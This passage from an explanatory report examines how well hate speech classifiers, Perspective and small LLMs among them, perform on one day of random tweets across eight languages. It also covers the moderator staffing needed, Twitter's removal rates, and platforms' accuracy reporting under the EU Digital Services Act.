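In most of the tests described so far, researchers either searched for posts likely to be abusive or wrote the posts themselves. On a platform, a classifier has to find a few abusive posts among a huge number of ordinary ones. To measure how well it does this, researchers have to label posts drawn at random.

### One day of Twitter

For *HateDay*, Tonneau and colleagues used a collection of all 375 million tweets posted over 24 hours in September 2022. They removed retweets and drew 20,000 tweets at random in each of eight languages: Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. To compare countries where most tweets are in English, they drew another 20,000 each from India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States, for a total of 240,000.

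The team chose only languages with at least one public hate speech dataset, so the results don't cover the languages with the least labelled data. This requirement excluded Japanese, the second most common language on Twitter that day, and the sample has no Ethiopian language either.

Three annotators labelled every tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority label was used. All three agreed on 93.4% of the tweets, but agreement is easy when most tweets are plainly harmless. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) later enlarged the dataset to 540,000 tweets and corrected the agreement for chance. The corrected scores ranged from 0.36 in Spanish to 0.65 in Turkish, where 1 is perfect agreement.

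*HateDay* tested the most downloaded open hate speech classifiers as of August 2024, up to five per language. It also tested Perspective's score for attacks on identity and two small LLMs, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23. Average precision across all models, languages and countries was 9.4% on the random tweets, compared with 40% on academic datasets and 87.2% on the HateCheck functional tests.

Much of this drop occurs because hate is rare in random tweets. Random scores would give an average precision of about 70% on HateCheck, where most cases are hateful, compared with 0.7% on the tweets. The drop therefore doesn't prove that classifiers make more errors on real posts. The results are still a problem for a platform, because even the best model couldn't get both precision and recall above 50% in any of the 12 samples.

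The two LLMs scored below Perspective in every language, reaching at most 7.6%. The method put them at a disadvantage because the team asked each LLM about a tweet three times and used the share of "hateful" answers as the tweet's score. Only four scores were possible, so many tweets tied.

### Do languages with more data do better?

The table gives the best average precision in each language and the number of labelled posts in public datasets.

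| Language | Public labelled posts | Best model | 95% margin | Best open classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 18,071 | 37.7% | ±6.0 | 16.0% |
| Spanish | 34,811 | 34.1% | ±6.2 | 11.6% |
| German | 60,680 | 19.3% | ±5.0 | 19.3% |
| Portuguese | 43,222 | 14.5% | ±6.9 | 3.1% |
| Indonesian | 14,306 | 11.1% | ±5.9 | 3.5% |
| Arabic | 464,260 | 10.2% | ±5.6 | 5.8% |
| English | 590,142 | 10.1% | ±3.5 | 9.0% |
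| Turkish | 115,408 | 6.5% | ±3.8 | 1.9% |

The best models averaged 23.1% in the five European languages and 9.3% in the other three. The three languages with the most labelled posts (English, Arabic and Turkish) have the three lowest scores, so a lack of labelled data doesn't seem to explain the gap. Across all 12 samples, the correlation between labelled data and average precision was −0.47, which could be due to chance.

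Labelled data may still be useful despite this result. Perspective had the best score in every language except German, and the number of public posts may have little to do with what Google trained it on. Perspective also doesn't officially support Turkish.

Differences in prevalence also make the raw scores hard to compare. Hate speech made up 0.4% of tweets in English, 1.0% in German and 0.3% in Indonesian. The best model did about 25 times better than random scores in English, 19 times in German and 37 times in Indonesian. By this rough measure, it did best in Indonesian and worst in German, although its raw score was higher in German than in English.

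Scores varied about as much between countries where tweets are mainly in English as between languages. The best average precision was 42.9% in India, 30.9% in Nigeria, 12.3% in the United States and 9.1% in Kenya. Hate speech was most common in India, which helps explain its high score.

The Nigerian results are not strong evidence for local classifiers, because the local classifier's lead disappeared on a larger sample. In the first test, an open classifier built for Nigerian tweets scored 30.9% and Perspective scored 8.6%. When Tonneau and colleagues tested both again on the enlarged sample in 2026, Perspective had the highest score, at only 5%. The *HateDay* labelling rules were partly based on the definition used to train the Nigerian classifier, which may have helped it in the first test.

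### Insults, quotations and politics

*HateDay* examined the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample to find out why precision was so low. On average, 32.3% of them were offensive but not hateful. In Arabic, English and Portuguese, offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones even at the top of the ranking. Offensive tweets are also much more common overall, from 2.5 for every hateful tweet in French to 19 in Portuguese, so a classifier has more chances to confuse the two.

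An offensive-language classifier would be right to flag these tweets, so the scores probably understate how well the tools would find offensive language.

Some neutral tweets also scored high. Many quoted someone else's hateful remarks. Others resembled common hateful phrases, such as one calling emigration a catastrophe. A third group was mostly replies that might have been hateful, but annotators couldn't tell without seeing the conversation.

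The team also looked at hateful tweets that scored below the top 1%. Attacks on political groups were over-represented among these misses in 10 of the 12 samples, and attacks based on gender in seven. *HateDay* counts political groups as possible targets of hate speech, and they were the targets of 66% of the hate in German. Academic datasets contain much less political hate.

Tonneau and colleagues therefore compared the targets of hate in academic datasets with those in the random tweets. Average precision was higher where the targets matched more closely, with a correlation of 0.76 across the 12 samples. The samples are few and also differ in how common hate is.

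The 2026 study offers some further support. When it excluded hate against political groups, which Twitter's policy does not protect, the share of English tweets that counted as hateful fell by about half, from 0.4% to 0.19%. The best average precision stayed about the same (10.1% before, 11% after). It should also have fallen by about half if the classifiers had ranked the remaining hate no better than before, so political hate was probably harder to detect than the rest.

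### A second test on the same day's tweets

For the 2026 study, Tonneau and colleagues used 30,000 random tweets per language. Perspective ranked hateful tweets best in all eight languages. The last column of the table shows Perspective's average precision divided by the average precision of random scores.

| Language | Share of tweets that are hateful | Average precision | Improvement over random scores |
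|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.60% | 31% | about 50 times |
| Turkish | 0.50% | 2% | about 4 times |
| Spanish | 0.32% | 28% | about 85 times |
| Arabic | 0.25% | 8% | about 30 times |
| German | 0.25% | 12% | about 50 times |
| English | 0.19% | 11% | about 55 times |
| Indonesian | 0.12% | 8% | about 65 times |
| Portuguese | 0.11% | 21% | about 200 times |

The adjustment is rough because average precision doesn't rise in exact proportion to prevalence, and the Portuguese sample contains only 32 hateful tweets. Still, it weakens the case for a divide between European and other languages. Indonesian does about as well as English, French and German. Turkish has the second-highest share of hate and by far the lowest score, so low prevalence can't explain its result. Hate was equally common in Arabic and German, but each sample has only about 75 hateful tweets, so the difference between their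 scores, 8% and 12%, could be chance.

The team also tested GPT-5.1, an LLM from 2025, by giving it a definition of hate speech and no training examples. It could find a large share of the hate, but most of the tweets it flagged were not hateful. This may be partly because the team instructed it to count even subtle or implicit negativity towards a group, while the annotators followed a policy against direct attacks and incitement. The test doesn't show what the strongest LLMs of late 2026 can do.

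*Bye Bye Perspective API* describes Perspective as the de facto standard for measuring toxicity in research, but the tool closes at the end of the year, and nobody will be able to repeat these results after that. Jigsaw stopped handling requests for access in February and offers no help with moving to another tool. *HateDay* suggests that replacing Perspective with the best open classifier of 2024 would lower average precision by about 22 points in French and Spanish, 11 in Portuguese and one in English, with no loss in German.

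### How much people would have to read

A platform can also use a classifier to choose which posts its moderators read. The share of all posts they have to read is

share reviewed = recall × prevalence / precision.

*HateDay* calculated that moderators would have to review at least 10% of all tweets to catch more than 80% of hate speech. In English, this would be 5.1 million tweets a day. At a prevalence of 0.4%, only about 3% of the reviewed tweets would be hateful. In Turkish, reviewing 10% of tweets would catch only about 40% of hate speech. Reviewing 1% of tweets would catch between 20% and 40% of hate speech in most of the samples.

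Moderators can achieve more by starting with the tweets that people are most likely to see. Two-thirds of hateful tweets got no likes, replies or shares in their first ten minutes, while the most popular 11% got 80% of all early engagement with hate. In the 2026 study, Tonneau and colleagues therefore ranked tweets by

priority = hate score × log(1 + early engagement).

They then simulated moderators who each read 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day, with three people checking every tweet. Preventing 80% of engagement with hate in all eight languages would take about 21,700 moderators and cost 7.9% of Twitter's annual revenue. With one person per tweet, it would take about 7,200 moderators and 2.6% of revenue.

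### Weak classifiers or too few moderators?

Tonneau and colleagues also ran the simulation with the moderator numbers the company reported in 2023. In the six languages with staffing figures, these moderators would have prevented an average of 24.5% of engagement with hate. Engagement would have fallen meaningfully in English, French and German, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese would have remained effectively unmoderated.

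Perspective can't be the main problem in Spanish or Portuguese, because it ranked hateful tweets better in both than in English or German. German had only a tenth as many tweets as Spanish, so German-speaking moderators could review a much larger share and would have reached about 25% of hateful tweets, compared with about 1% in Spanish. More Spanish-speaking moderators would therefore help even without a better classifier.

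Arabic has nearly as many tweets as Spanish, and Perspective ranks hate less well in Arabic. Matching the results in German would therefore take at least ten times as many moderators.

The staffing figures are imperfect. They come from an EU filing for August to October 2023, after the company had cut staff, and may leave out people who moderated Spanish or Portuguese from outside the EU. The simulation also assumes that, in every language, 31% of moderators' work concerns hate speech.

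### What Twitter took down

Tonneau and colleagues checked the tweets again five months later and found that only 20.4% of the hateful ones were gone. Users had probably deleted some of these themselves. Account suspensions, which are certainly the platform's decision, accounted for 8.6 of the 20.4 percentage points.

The share of posts removed ranged from 9.4% in Portuguese to 25.9% in English, but the samples were too small to show a real difference between languages. The share in German was 16.2%, although German law at the time allowed fines for large platforms that systematically failed to remove illegal posts.

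These removal rates are poor evidence of how well Twitter moderated hate. In Arabic, 22.4% of hateful tweets had disappeared, slightly more than average. But Twitter had suspended 27.3% of Arabic users whose sampled tweets were not hateful, compared with 12.0% of those who had posted hate. Most of the suspensions must have had other causes, such as spam.

Across all eight languages, hateful tweets were only 2.6 percentage points more likely to disappear than other tweets, and that difference could be due to chance. Scams were 29 points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely. Tweets with explicit calls for violence were no more likely to disappear than other hateful tweets. Twitter therefore seems to have enforced its hate speech policy weakly in every language, whatever its classifiers could detect. Its sale in October 2022 fell within the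 five months, but the previous moderation team stayed for about the first month.

### What EU law requires platforms to publish

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation systems. Under Article 42, very large platforms, those with at least 45 million users in the EU, must break down the accuracy indicators by each of the 24 official EU languages, which don't include Arabic or Turkish.

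Very large platforms must report twice a year (European Commission, *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity*, 2026). The first reports in a common format cover the second half of 2025 and were due in February 2026.

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked the reports of eight platforms. Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 languages, LinkedIn for 22 and X for seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country, and Pinterest reported by neither language nor country. The reports cover at most 77 of the 192 required combinations of platform and language. The true number may be lower, because the audit elsewhere lists LinkedIn among the platforms that reported by country.

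Snapchat said that it generally doesn't track the language of its content. Countries are a poor substitute for languages because Belgium, for example, has three official languages, and a French error rate would have to combine posts from Belgium, France and Luxembourg.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the DSA's transparency rules, the first fine under the law.

### Why the platforms' figures aren't comparable

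Trujillo and colleagues published each platform's overall figures but not its results by language. These overall figures already show how differently the platforms measure their errors. From accuracy, precision (q) and recall (r), we can calculate how much of the content in a platform's test broke its rules:

share breaking the rules = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − r) + r(1 − q) / q].

The numerator is the share of all decisions that were wrong. The denominator is the number of missed posts and false alarms per post that broke the rules. The table's last column gives the result, assuming that a platform calculated all three figures from the same content.

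| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share breaking the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| YouTube, without ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 3% to 10% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 75% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
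| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |

Facebook and Instagram seem to have calculated their figures from something close to ordinary content. Most of that content breaks no rules, so Facebook can report an accuracy that rounds to 100% while missing almost half of the violations. Pinterest, TikTok and X probably used mostly content that had already been flagged. The calculation would then leave out unflagged violations, which would make recall look high. X's 98.7% is therefore not evidence that it catches more abuse than Facebook.

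Snapchat's figures for accuracy, precision and recall can't all describe the same set of decisions, because a system with 94% precision and 95% recall must have an accuracy of at least 89%. YouTube's recall of 0.15% is also hard to interpret, since the company reported 99.96% for ads.

The figures cover every type of violation a platform moderates automatically, so they don't show how well it detects offensive language. A system that is good at finding spam could score high and still miss most insults in Polish. The mix of violations may also differ between languages, which would make even complete figures by language hard to compare.

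Each platform also measures errors against its own rules, which change. Tech Policy Press' *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA* notes that in early 2025 Meta began to allow more derogatory language, particularly about immigrants and trans people. A classifier's failure to flag an insult could therefore have counted as a miss before the change and as a correct decision after it.

Platforms must also submit a record of each moderation decision to a public EU database, but these records aren't enough to establish which figures to trust. For the second half of 2025, LinkedIn reported 4.01 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms of service, but the database contains only 150,000. For YouTube, again excluding ads, the figures are 29.95 million and 170,000. For Facebook and Instagram, the two sources differ by less than 10%.

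### Complaints and test reports

User complaints provide some independent evidence about moderation. Appeals Centre Europe, a body certified under the DSA to settle disputes between users and platforms, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, according to Davies (2026). It sided with the user in 70% of about 1,400 cases about hate speech that platforms had left up. The most hate speech complaints came from France, followed by Belgium and Italy.

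These cases show that platforms leave up posts that break their own rules, but the 70% figure is not a miss rate, because people choose which decisions to dispute. The number of complaints from a country also depends partly on how many users know about the centre. The published results don't separate posts that a classifier missed from posts that a human moderator decided to keep.

The European Commission runs a more systematic check under a voluntary code on illegal hate speech. For up to six weeks, organisations with expertise in hate speech report posts to the platforms, which have promised to review at least half of the reports within 24 hours. All the platforms covered except X disputed a significant share of the cases or classified them as errors, often because the organisations had apparently used the wrong reporting channel. The exercise mainly measures how quickly platforms respond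 to posts that someone has already found, so it can't show how much abuse their classifiers miss in each language.
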